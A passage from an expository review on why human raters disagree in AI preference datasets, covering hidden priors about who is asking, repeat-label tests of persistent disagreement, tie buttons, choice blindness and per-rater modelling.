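where σ_P² is the variance of the prior and σ_L² the variance of the evidence. A person with a prior variance of 4 and an evidence variance of 2 puts a weight of two thirds on the splashes. So does a person with variances of 2 and 1. Their guesses reveal the ratio but not the two variances separately. Goodwin and colleagues tried to measure the noise in a separate task with no prior, but that measure had an intraclass correlation of only 0.36 and did not even distinguish widely scattered splashes from narrow ones.

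A person's prior is also hard to separate from how much they dislike different errors. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone whose responses fall short of a target. They may expect targets to be close, or they may know the target is far away but especially dislike overshooting. In simulated data, the researchers could estimate either the prior or the dislike of errors well if they knew the other, but struggled to estimate both together.

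A habit of answering one way can look like a prior. One participant in Pálffy and colleagues' study reported deliberately answering "left" whenever the motion was ambiguous, and did so 91% of the time. From the answers alone, this would look like a strong prior for leftward motion. The researchers excluded that person, but the remaining participants' milder leanings to the left or right were highly stable over the week. Stability therefore can't show that a pattern of answers comes from a prior.

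### Designs that separate them

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014) warned in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception* that different combinations of prior, noise and cost can produce indistinguishable behaviour.

*Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* (Hahn, Wang and Wei, September 2026) works out when a person's prior can be recovered from tasks in which they estimate a single continuous quantity, such as the angle of a line. If every trial has the same small amount of noise, the data show how precisely people perceive each angle, but they can't be used to separate the prior from the loss function, which describes how much errors matter. In one simulation with 10,000 trials, models with various wrong loss functions fitted the data as well as the correct model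 did, but gave priors with too much or too little weight on vertical and horizontal lines.

The solution is to vary the noise, for example by showing the line for a shorter or longer time. A prior has more influence when the evidence is poor, while the cost function stays the same, so the two predict different changes in people's errors. Hahn and colleagues prove that two noise levels are enough to separate the two in nearly all models of this kind, even if the experimenter doesn't know how large the noise is. In their simulations, going from one noise level to four could help more than doubling the number of trials. They found the same pattern in real data on line angles. With 2,000 trials at one viewing time, the best and worst cost functions fitted almost equally well, but they could be told apart when 2,000 trials were split between two very different viewing times.

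Straub and colleagues had seen this in a simulation, where 45 trials at each of two noise levels separated prior from cost better than 90 trials at either level alone. But their model is one of the theorem's few exceptions. Its noise grows in proportion to the quantity, and its prior is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, which is a common choice for time and distance. Hahn and colleagues show that extra noise levels can't fully identify the cost function in this case. They suggest first exposing people to an unusual range of stimuli, which should change the prior.

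A developer can vary the evidence in a prompt in much the same way, by adding clues about the asker. Three hypothetical raters each choose the plain response to the p-value question 77% of the time when it appears first. The first is a typical member of group 1. The second is more confident that the asker is a beginner, at 90%, but chooses more erratically, so every gap counts for only three quarters as much. The third sees a 50% chance that the asker is a beginner but tends to choose whichever response comes first, which adds 1.2 points to that response's score. The table shows how often each would choose the plain response if the prompt included a remark five times as likely to come from a student, or if the responses swapped places.

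| Rater | Original | With the remark | Order swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% beginner, ordinary noise | 77% | 44% | 77% |
| 90% beginner, more noise | 77% | 61% | 77% |
| 50% beginner, favours the first response | 77% | 47% | 23% |

The remark separates the noisier rater from the other two but barely distinguishes a prior from a habit. Swapping the order exposes only the habit. Repeating the original pair would not separate the three, because each rater would give the same answer twice about 64% of the time. But repeats do show how much of a person's behaviour any model could predict, as they did in the face experiment.

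### What preference data would need

A preference dataset for recovering raters' priors would need a rater identifier on every label and many ambiguous prompts per rater, preferably on one topic. Some prompts would appear in several versions, with no clue, a weak clue or a strong clue about the asker. Some response pairs would be repeated later in the opposite order. The developer should also shuffle the prompts, because a rater who thinks that a run of prompts came from one person might carry over an impression of the asker from each prompt to the next. Glasauer and Shi (2022), in *Individual beliefs about temporal continuity explain variation of perceptual biases*, argue that people differ partly in whether they believe successive stimuli are connected.

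A second task would be the strongest check, as it was with faces. The developer could estimate a rater's prior from their preferences, then ask the rater to guess who sent a new set of prompts. If the estimate predicted those guesses, it would be unlikely to be just a quirk of comparing responses.

The mathematical results from perception don't transfer directly to preference data. Hahn and colleagues say their framework does not cover discrete or high-dimensional variables. "Beginner or student" is a discrete variable, and the full range of people who might send a prompt is high-dimensional. Preference labels are also forced choices. For forced choices between two noisy stimuli, the researchers' guarantee requires three noise levels instead of two, and early simulations suggest that such tasks may also need more trials.

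Language also lacks an agreed feature space. Houlsby and colleagues could measure how far apart two faces were, so they could use an answer about one face to learn something about similar faces. There is no comparable measure of how close "What is a p-value?" is to "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?", and two prompts with similar wording may bring very different askers to mind. A developer could avoid part of this problem by choosing one dimension in advance, such as how much the asker already knows, and writing prompts that vary along it.

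Values are harder to recover. A person who says which of two faces is more familiar has little reason to care about the answer, but a rater's choice depends both on who they think is asking and on what they think that person should get. Houlsby and colleagues suggest extending their method to moral beliefs, using statistical models of questionnaire answers. That might measure a rater's values, but it would not show how much those values influenced a particular preference. To test this, a developer could have each rater compare the two p-value responses twice, once when told that the asker is a beginner and once when told that the asker is a student.

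## Why raters disagree in preference datasets

Developers built existing preference datasets to train and compare models, not to recover raters' assumptions. But some datasets keep every rater's label, so researchers can find the pairs that raters disagreed on and study why.

*Diverging Preferences* did this for two datasets whose prompts came mostly from real users. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs. They chose the better response or called a tie, and said whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset of about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a gap of 1 between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. NVIDIA's original release left out the pairs with high disagreement, so the researchers used the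 full set of individual labels.

A pair of responses counts as diverging here if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Direct conflicts, with significant preferences on both sides, made up 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Overall agreement was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. Standard reward models and AI judges still tend to pick a clear winner on diverging pairs.

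### Ten causes

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each, and could assign more than one cause to a pair. They agreed moderately well. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. A measure that gives credit for partial overlap was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

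| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% | Priors |
| Complexity (assumed expertise) | Explaining Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% | Priors |
| Verbosity | 356 or 53 words on gold and silver necklaces | 38% | 44% | Mostly values |
| Format | A list or headings to compare two hot pots | 20% | 32% | Mostly values |
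| Aesthetic taste | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% | Values |
| Safety | Physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% | Values or priors |
| Capabilities | Attempting a garbled sum or declining it | 4% | 4% | Values or priors |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% | Values or priors |
| Two kinds of refusal | A question with a prejudiced premise | 20% | 0% | Mostly values |
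| Errors | A wrong answer about number theory | 14% | 24% | Mistakes |

The last column is an interpretation, not a finding of the study. The researchers inferred the causes from the prompts and responses and did not ask the raters to explain their choices. The percentages in each column add to about 160%, so a typical diverging pair had more than one possible cause.

The first two rows look most like hidden priors. One response to the PostgreSQL prompt described itself as a database server, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Which is better depends on what the asker wanted, which is unclear from the prompt. Complexity is an example of the p-value problem in real data.

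Between 20% and 30% of diverging pairs in MultiPref, and between 22% and 32% in HelpSteer2, had at least one of the two causes, depending on how often the causes occurred together. That would be about 8–12% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5–8% in HelpSteer2. These estimates are rough because the samples were small. Even in a sample of 100 pairs, a reported 10% is compatible with a true figure from about 5% to 18%.

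Priors may also contribute to the disagreement in other rows. Disputes over length are the most common kind, and many are probably a matter of taste. But a rater who imagines someone in a hurry will favour the 53-word answer about necklaces, and one who imagines someone who can't decide may favour the 356-word answer. A rater may accept the question about overthrowing the government because they picture a game designer or because they think an assistant should rarely refuse, and the text of the pair is the same either way.

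Differences in knowledge can produce stable groups of raters, even when one group is right and the other is wrong. For example, a rater who knows number theory will repeatedly catch mistakes in it that other raters miss. Disagreement over errors may therefore be partly stable, although it looks like the best candidate for ordinary noise because raters can easily miss a mistake in a long answer.

No row covers raters who interpret the instruction differently. The coders could not have detected this cause, because the instruction was the same for every pair. HelpSteer2's raters scored "helpfulness", a word that Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to interpret differently. A rater who takes it to mean completeness would consistently choose longer answers, and a coder would attribute the resulting disagreements to verbosity.

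*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than rater error, with more than 75% of it influenced by factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt. The examples show that raters often had a sensible reason to disagree, but not that they acted on it. The researchers also coded only pairs that raters disagreed on. If responses differ in length just as often when raters agree, length does not explain much of the disagreement. The mix of causes also depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset that Anthropic compiled to study harmlessness, which may be why disputes over safety and styles of refusal are common there and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample.

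As with the dress, having to choose between two answers can make people look more opposed than they are. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia whether responses were acceptable, with three people judging the three responses to each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one response. The researchers see this as a sign of coexisting cultural and historical perspectives, such as dating Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted that share at random, a majority would still have accepted more than one response on about 80% of prompts. The result is good evidence that people often find several answers acceptable, but not that they hold different assumptions.

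### Differences between people and countries

Other datasets record each rater's background, so researchers can test whether it explains the disagreement. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described their background and what they wanted from AI, then talked to a selection of 21 models about topics of their choice and scored the responses on a slider. The researchers told the models to keep responses under 50 words, which left raters less room to disagree about length.

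Model rankings depended on where participants came from. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Chance may account for part of these shifts, because rankings also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so rankings may have differed between regions because people asked about different things. But people still differed when they happened to ask the same question, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

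A newer and larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), found that age mattered more than ethnicity or politics. In it, 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. These participants also chose their own topics. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a small difference in opinion could move a model several places.

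*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It avoided the problem of differing topics by giving each participant 20 prompts from the same set of 60 everyday prompts. Participants chose among four responses to each prompt. For most prompts, three of the responses varied either from traditional to secular values or from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. These two scales explain much of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey. The fourth response was a model's default answer.

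People within each country differed widely on both scales, but the five countries looked much alike. The researchers suggest that everyday requests, such as travel tips, may not reveal the national differences that appear when people answer questions about God or abortion. Nationality would then poorly predict a rater's choices on ordinary prompts.

The spread within countries may be partly chance. The main analysis left out choices of the default answer, which made up 61% of choices in the US. If the prompts were evenly divided between the two scales, that leaves about three choices per scale for the average American. Someone who picked at random three times among a traditional, a balanced and a secular response would have an average score away from the exact midpoint 74% of the time.

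The same project produced Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. These explanations could reveal assumptions that a coder would otherwise have to guess, although the dress studies suggest that people can't always report them.

Zhang and colleagues also changed how they generated the responses. When they sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set contained no traditional answer, or no security-minded one, in 60–80% of cases, so raters with different values would have had little to disagree about. For Community Alignment, they asked a model to write several responses at once that represented diverse values. Hidden priors are also hard to detect when the responses are too similar. If both answers to the p-value question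 are plain, the two groups of raters may agree perfectly, and the dataset will not show their different assumptions about the asker.

### How much recorded traits explain

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of harm ratings, gives the clearest figures on how well a rater's background predicts their judgements. Its 100 raters each scored all 150 prompts, most of them borderline cases, from 0 (benign) to 100 (most harmful). The researchers also recorded the raters' demographics, values, empathy and experience of online abuse.

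These traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved child harm or crime, explained 27%. People who had experienced more online toxicity tended to give higher harm ratings, and more educated raters tended to give lower ones. Race, religion and income did not predict ratings on their own.

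Raters could still differ a lot despite the low figure for traits. As Li and colleagues point out, most of the variation lies between prompts, and a trait that stays the same for every prompt cannot explain that variation. A fairer test would measure how much of the variation between raters the traits explain. They may explain little of that too, because none of them measures whom a rater imagined behind the prompt. One prompt that divided raters asked which objects academic studies most often document in self-harm cases. A rater who pictures a researcher and one who pictures a person at risk could reasonably give very different ratings, whatever their age or education.

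A person's own earlier labels might explain disagreement that traits don't. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and had them compare four models without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, participants rated a model trained on pooled PRISM labels 4.3 points higher than an off-the-shelf model. A version also trained on each participant's own labels scored only another 1.5 points higher.

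Most of the benefit therefore came from preferences that people share, or at least from what a model can learn without knowing who is asking. But the small gain is weak evidence that people are alike, because the median PRISM participant had made only 19 comparisons, on varied topics. The calculation for the p-value example showed that this is too few to estimate one person's prior with any precision. Participants' stated preferences had changed little, with 92% agreeing that the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023 still reflected what they wanted.

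### Whether the same raters split each time

All these results count disagreements pair by pair or compare averages between groups the researchers defined in advance. They can't show whether the same raters fall on the same side from one item to the next, as a stable hidden prior would produce.

Suppose the raters in the p-value example also judge a second pair of the same kind. With two equal groups, 54% of raters choose the plain response on each pair, and 61% choose the same type of response both times. If there are instead no groups, and every rater has a 54% chance of choosing the plain response each time, the totals are the same, but only 50% of raters choose the same type of response both times.

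An analyst can see the difference only by following individual raters across shared items. PluriHarms allows this because every rater scored every item, and Community Alignment allows it for the prompts that many people judged. PRISM mostly does not, because participants wrote their own prompts. Even where items overlap, some raters may be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people in both PRISM and PluriHarms often gave conflicting scores to very similar prompts.

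## Testing whether a disagreement is stable

The most direct way to test whether raters make the same choice each time is to show them the same pair twice. Few preference datasets include repeat labels. Most contain one forced choice from each rater on each pair, often without identifying the rater, and collecting more labels of that kind does not help test consistency.

### What one label per rater leaves open

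Suppose 100 raters each compare the same two responses once, and 50 choose each response. They may form two groups that would make the same choices every time. They may all be wavering and could choose either response on a given day. Or they may all find the responses equally good and pick one only because the form has no option for a tie.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that single anonymous choices cannot distinguish these situations. They code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. A rater's leaning, m, is their chance of choosing A minus their chance of choosing B. Three quantities then describe a pair:

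- Average preference, μ, is the mean of m across raters.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m across raters. It is 0 if every rater has the same leaning, and 1 if two equal groups always choose opposite responses.
- The non-binary share, α, is the share of answers that would be a tie, a refusal or "cannot say" if the form allowed them.

Single choices determine μ, because the share of labels for A is (1 + μ)/2. They determine nothing else. According to the theorem, the same share is compatible with every combination of α and τ that satisfies

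α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The proof constructs a population of raters for each combination. If all raters are identical, τ is 0. If each rater always chooses A, always chooses B or always has no preference, τ reaches its upper limit. Mixing the two populations gives every value in between.

In the p-value example, 54% of labels favour the plain response, so μ is 0.08. Persistent disagreement could then be anything from 0 to 0.99, and the non-binary share anything from 0 to 0.92. Collecting more labels would make the 54% estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow either range. If two of the possible situations call for different remedies, any rule that uses only these labels will pick the wrong remedy at least half the time in one of them.

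### The repeat-label test

Repeat labels reveal τ through a simple comparison. For two labels coded +1 or −1, the chance that they differ is half of 1 minus their average product. Labels from two different raters have an average product of μ². Two labels from the same rater have an average product of m², which has to be averaged over raters. Therefore:

Disagreement between two raters = (1 − μ²)/2

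Disagreement of one rater with themselves = (1 − mean of m²)/2

Difference = (mean of m² − μ²)/2 = τ/2

Persistent disagreement is twice the difference between how often different raters disagree about a pair and how often raters contradict their own earlier answer, so a developer needs only these two percentages to calculate it.

| Raters | Labels for A | Two raters disagree | One rater disagrees with themselves | Ties, if allowed | τ |
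|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm groups | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Everyone finds the responses equal | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| The two p-value groups | 54% | 49.7% | 39.2% | 0% | 0.21 |

In the p-value example, raters in group 1 would contradict themselves on 36% of repeats and raters in group 2 on 43%, an average of 39.2%. Two different raters would disagree 49.7% of the time. The difference is 10.5 points, so τ is 0.21.

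τ is low here, even though the two groups lean in opposite directions, because the example assumes that each rater's own choices are noisy, and this noise accounts for about four fifths of the disagreement between raters. A low τ on one pair therefore doesn't rule out groups. τ also depends on who was hired, and would be 0.18 with seven raters from group 1 for every three from group 2. It doesn't show how many groups there are, either. Finding that out means identifying a mixture, which takes labels on several items.

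### Adding a tie button

Repeating a question does not reveal hidden ties, because raters who are torn between two responses and raters who see no difference between them both contradict themselves half the time, as the table shows. Repeats established that τ was 0.21 for the p-value pair, but up to 78% of the answers could still be coin flips by raters with no preference.

A button for "tie" or "cannot say" measures the non-binary share directly. Suppose 44 out of 100 raters choose A, 36 choose B and 20 press the button. Average preference is 0.44 − 0.36 = 0.08, and the non-binary share is 0.20. Without the button, those 20 would have had to choose, and an even split among them would have made the result 54 to 46, as in the p-value example. The button alone is weak evidence about stability, since τ could still be anything from 0 to 0.79 in this case.

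The theorem assumes that people with no preference split evenly, which is the most favourable case for forced choices. If all 20 undecided raters picked whichever response came first, A would get 64% of the labels when shown first and 44% when shown second. Randomising the order would correct for this, but it wouldn't correct for a habit of picking the longer response. Saravanan and colleagues show that when developers don't know how undecided raters choose, forced labels don't determine even the average preference.

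They also show that a single button for non-binary answers gives only their total, while separate buttons for ties and for responses that a rater cannot compare give the share of each. Hidden priors are a good reason to offer more than one button. A rater who thinks the asker is equally likely to be a beginner or a student has an expected gap of zero on the p-value pair, but would not call the two responses equally good for either person. A button marked "depends on who is asking" would record this judgment. If raters label some pairs twice with these buttons, the developer can see whether the same people press them both times.

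### How many labels the test needs

Under the paper's error bounds, a developer would need about 3,500 pairs of repeat labels and 14,000 single labels to be 95% sure of estimating τ for one pair to within 0.1. Estimating the non-binary share takes only about 185 labels, because the button measures it directly.

These bounds cover the worst case. By the paper's variance formula, about 370 pairs of repeat labels, with a few hundred single labels, would usually be enough for the p-value pair. That is still far more than anyone is likely to collect on one item. It is more realistic to estimate the average τ over a collection. If 20 raters repeated each of 500 items, the 10,000 pairs of labels would give the average to within about 0.02. The estimate would be somewhat less precise if the same raters repeated many items. The developer would then know how much of the disagreement in the collection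 is stable, but not which items it comes from.

Small samples also bias the estimate of τ downward if a developer estimates μ from the labels on an item and squares it, because the square of a noisy estimate is too large on average. With five single labels on the p-value pair, the estimate of τ would average about 0.01 instead of 0.21. A developer can avoid this bias by counting how often each rater disagrees with every other rater on the item, which doesn't require estimating μ.

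Saravanan and colleagues validated their results only on synthetic data generated from the constructions in their proofs. In one simulation, 360 items were either noisy, stably divided or full of hidden ties. A rule based on single choices did no better than chance at telling the three types apart, and only combining repeats with a tie option identified all three reliably. These results confirm the algebra but don't show how people behave when they see a pair for the second time.

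### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Survey researchers have long known that people give answers they would not repeat. Ghafouri and colleagues apply two concepts from survey research to preference data. One is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who asked the same people the same political questions months apart and found that, on several issues, the two sets of answers were only weakly related.

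A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. People may choose A over B and then give B the higher score, or decide differently about a "90% survival rate" than about a "10% mortality rate".

Non-attitudes and constructed preferences would look different in a repeat-label test. Raters with non-attitudes should often contradict themselves and, if ties are allowed, often choose them. A constructed preference might stay the same on an exact repeat, because the same wording brings the same considerations to mind, but change when the wording changes. So might an assumption about the asker that a rater forms again at each reading of the prompt. An exact repeat therefore tests only whether an answer is stable under one wording.

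To see how common unstable answers are, Ghafouri and colleagues looked in PRISM and PluriHarms for cases where a rater scored very similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 136 conflicts among 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In a robustness check in the same paper, it was 55% of 43,933 pairs.

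Many of the 136 PRISM conflicts may not be contradictions. All but one involved identical prompts, but only 65 also involved identical responses. The task requires raters to judge the responses, so a rater can consistently give different scores to two different responses to the same prompt.

Requiring the same model as well left 44 exact repeats, whose scores differed by 35 points on average. One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 conflicts to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, 4 to mistakes such as not reading the response, and 1 to a real but unsettled opinion. They inferred these causes from the content; for example, they counted a greeting as a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain the change. Because they examined only repeats that conflicted, they could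 not estimate how often exact repeats conflict, which a developer would need to know to calculate τ.

### Similar prompts are not exact repeats

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings. They judged three pairs of prompts to be equivalent, and 17% of the paired ratings for these prompts differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to one request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

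But raters may have sensible reasons to treat similar prompts differently. In one of the three pairs, both prompts asked about reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses. One asked how a security researcher would do it without exploiting what they found. The other came from someone who claimed to be studying penetration testing and wanted detailed steps. One rater scored them 93 and 12 for harm, and 22% of raters gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart. The prompts suggest different askers with different intentions, so a stable hidden prior could explain such gaps just as well as sensitivity to surface wording, which is the researchers' explanation.

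The average ratings for this pair were almost the same, at 48 and 49, so the changes in one direction nearly cancelled those in the other. Individual ratings can change a lot even when the average barely changes. For the reactor prompts the averages differed by 15 points, which suggests that the wording shifted many raters' answers in the same direction.

Removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, but this finding also needs careful interpretation. The researchers measured inconsistency by how much each rater's scores varied across different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, relative to how much that rater's scores varied in general. They did not compare repeated ratings of the same prompt, so a rater who sharply distinguishes mild from serious privacy violations would count as inconsistent.

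Raters classed as more consistent gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. If the analysis covered all 150 prompts, the 18.6% figure is roughly these two counts combined, and drawing only from the more consistent half would have flipped about 11% of verdicts. Under either figure, the choice of raters affects the verdict. It is unknown whether the removed raters would have contradicted themselves if they had rated exactly the same item twice.

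### Choice blindness

Another experiment tested whether raters notice when someone else changes their answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people online to compare pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. On four of each person's 20 trials, the page asking for an explanation showed only the response they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their choice.

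Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the interval treats the swaps as independent even though each person contributed four. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and found it at a similar rate, 87%, in an earlier experiment with photographs of faces.

Some participants defended the response they had rejected. One chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but after the responses were swapped, praised the other one, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate". Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they remembered something of it.

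The experiment shows that raters are poor at checking a record of their own choices. Raters didn't judge the same pair again, so we can't tell from this result whether they would choose differently a second time. A rater could overlook a swap and still pick the same response every time.

Wu also reports that participants agreed with the existing labels on these pairs only 56% of the time, and suggests that many labels may be unstable. But agreement between different people can't establish that, because two groups with firm, opposing preferences would produce the same low figure.

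Like the dress studies, the result suggests that developers shouldn't rely on people's own accounts of what they assumed. Developers should also avoid showing raters their earlier answer before asking the same question again, because seeing it could influence the new answer. Wu cites research in which people whose choices of faces had been secretly reversed carried the false preference into later choices.

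Developers are unlikely to notice unstable labels from a reward model's accuracy. In a separate experiment, Wu trained two reward models on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, after reversing a random share of its labels. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The preferred response's average lead in score fell much faster. It halved when 16% of labels were reversed for one model and 33% for the other.

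### Changes in the rater's state

A rater's answers can also change because the rater does. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, define a rater state shift as a sustained change in someone's mood, attention or self-control brought about by working conditions. They are mainly concerned with stressful or distressing work. Their model replaces the fixed score of a response with one that depends on the rater's state s:

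P(rater in state s chooses A over B) = σ(r_A(s) − r_B(s))

The reward model then learns from an average over the states the raters were in. If those states shift ratings independently around a stable preference, the shifts mostly cancel out. But if a whole team works under the same pressure for weeks, their ratings may all shift in the same direction, and collecting more labels under those conditions will not correct this.

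Suppose that tired raters prefer plain responses, and that fatigue adds 0.8 to the p-value gap in both groups. The chance of choosing the plain response would rise from 77% to 88% in group 1 and from 31% to 50% in group 2. The overall share would rise from 54% to 69%, even though no rater's assumption about the asker had changed. If the raters were equally tired on both occasions, the repeat-label test would not reveal the shift. To detect it, the developer would have to compare labels from different times of day or different stages of the project.

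Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, with a plan for auditing models, and do not claim to have found the effect in any deployed system. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate or label harmful content rather than people who rank responses. Preference datasets rarely include the information needed to check for the effect, such as time on task, breaks and what the rater had just read.

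### Collecting repeats

The repeat-label formula assumes that a rater's second answer is a fresh judgement. If the rater remembers the first answer and repeats it, the disagreement will look more stable than it is. Suppose there were no groups, and every rater had a 54% chance of choosing the plain response. If raters copied their first answer from memory on 21% of repeats, they would contradict themselves 39.2% of the time, and the test would give a τ of 0.21, the same as for the two real groups.

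Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and showing the repeat in a different session where possible. For more demanding work, they suggest a delay of one to two weeks. Raters may forget a routine question after 20 items, but probably not a striking one, such as a request for a bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky". A longer delay also keeps a passing mood from affecting both answers and looking like a lasting trait.

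Long delays can also cause problems, because raters may change. They gain experience, receive new instructions or learn more about who uses the product. If one rater in ten had moved to the other p-value group by the time of the repeat, the estimate of τ would fall from 0.21 to 0.17. It therefore makes sense to repeat some items after a short delay, such as a day, and other items of the same kind after a longer one, such as two weeks. If raters contradict themselves much more often after two weeks than after a day, memory, mood or real change affected the answers.

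Fatigue is easier to handle in the design. Developers can place originals and repeats at random points in a session, so the repeats don't all come at the end, and record the time and the rater's workload. When they calculate disagreement between raters, they can compare one rater's first label with another rater's second label, so that a shift affecting everyone doesn't distort the estimate. Swapping the order of the responses on the repeat shows whether a rater tends to choose the first one.

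As a starting point for routine checks, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per rater. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 project.

They also suggest excluding or reviewing raters who contradict themselves too often. With so few repeats, this could do more harm than good. If each rater repeated 20 items like the p-value pair, and the developer dropped everyone who gave the same answer on fewer than 60%, the pool would lose about a quarter of group 1 and about half of group 2, whose answers vary more because their preference is weaker. The share of labels for the plain response would rise from 54% to 59%. Repeats are more useful for measuring stability across the whole pool than for deciding which raters to trust.

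### Stable for what reason

A high τ shows lasting differences between raters, but many such differences have nothing to do with who the raters think is asking. Saravanan and colleagues point out that persistent disagreement may equally reflect different values, standards of evaluation or readings of the task.

The rater described earlier who thinks plain explanations mislead beginners has the same expected gap as a group 2 rater, so persistent disagreement would still be 0.21 if such raters replaced group 2. Repeats also don't reveal different readings of "helpful". To find those, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters or testing for measurement invariance, meaning that a question means the same thing to different groups.

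Repeating a comparison keeps the prompt, the responses and the instruction the same, so the cause of the raters' disagreement stays the same too. To identify that cause, a developer has to change one of those three things.

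## Modelling each rater separately

The repeat-label test measures how much of a disagreement lasts, but it can't predict how a particular rater will judge a new pair. Researchers in language technology have built models that try to predict this, mostly for tasks such as detecting irony or hate speech. Their approach, perspectivist annotation, keeps and models each rater's labels without merging them into one answer.

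### The objection to a single correct label

Older methods assume that each item has one true label. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, for example, estimates that label together with each rater's error rates. According to *Beyond Consensus*, Aroyo and Welty were early critics of this assumption in 2015, and Cabitza and colleagues formalized perspectivism in 2023. Critics argue that a majority vote hides minority views and, on difficult tasks, lets many non-experts outvote a few experts.

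Perspectivism also changes what counts as a mistake. Chew and colleagues describe two versions of their measurement model. In the first, each item has a single true label, and any other label is an error. In the second, each rater has their own true label for the item, and makes an error only by giving a different one. Under the second version, a group 2 rater who picks the plain response to the p-value question has made an error, even though most labels favour that response.

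The approach needs a rater identifier on every label and raters who have labelled enough items in common. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained raters had labelled for moral content, and found that some sets of raters had few or no tweets in common. If two raters never see the same items, an analyst can't easily tell whether their labels differ because of the raters or because of the items.

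### Predicting only the spread

A model can also predict only the spread of answers, for instance that 54% of raters will choose the plain response. This would warn a developer that the pair is divisive, but wouldn't show which raters would choose which response. A developer who has predictions for individual raters can average them to get the spread.

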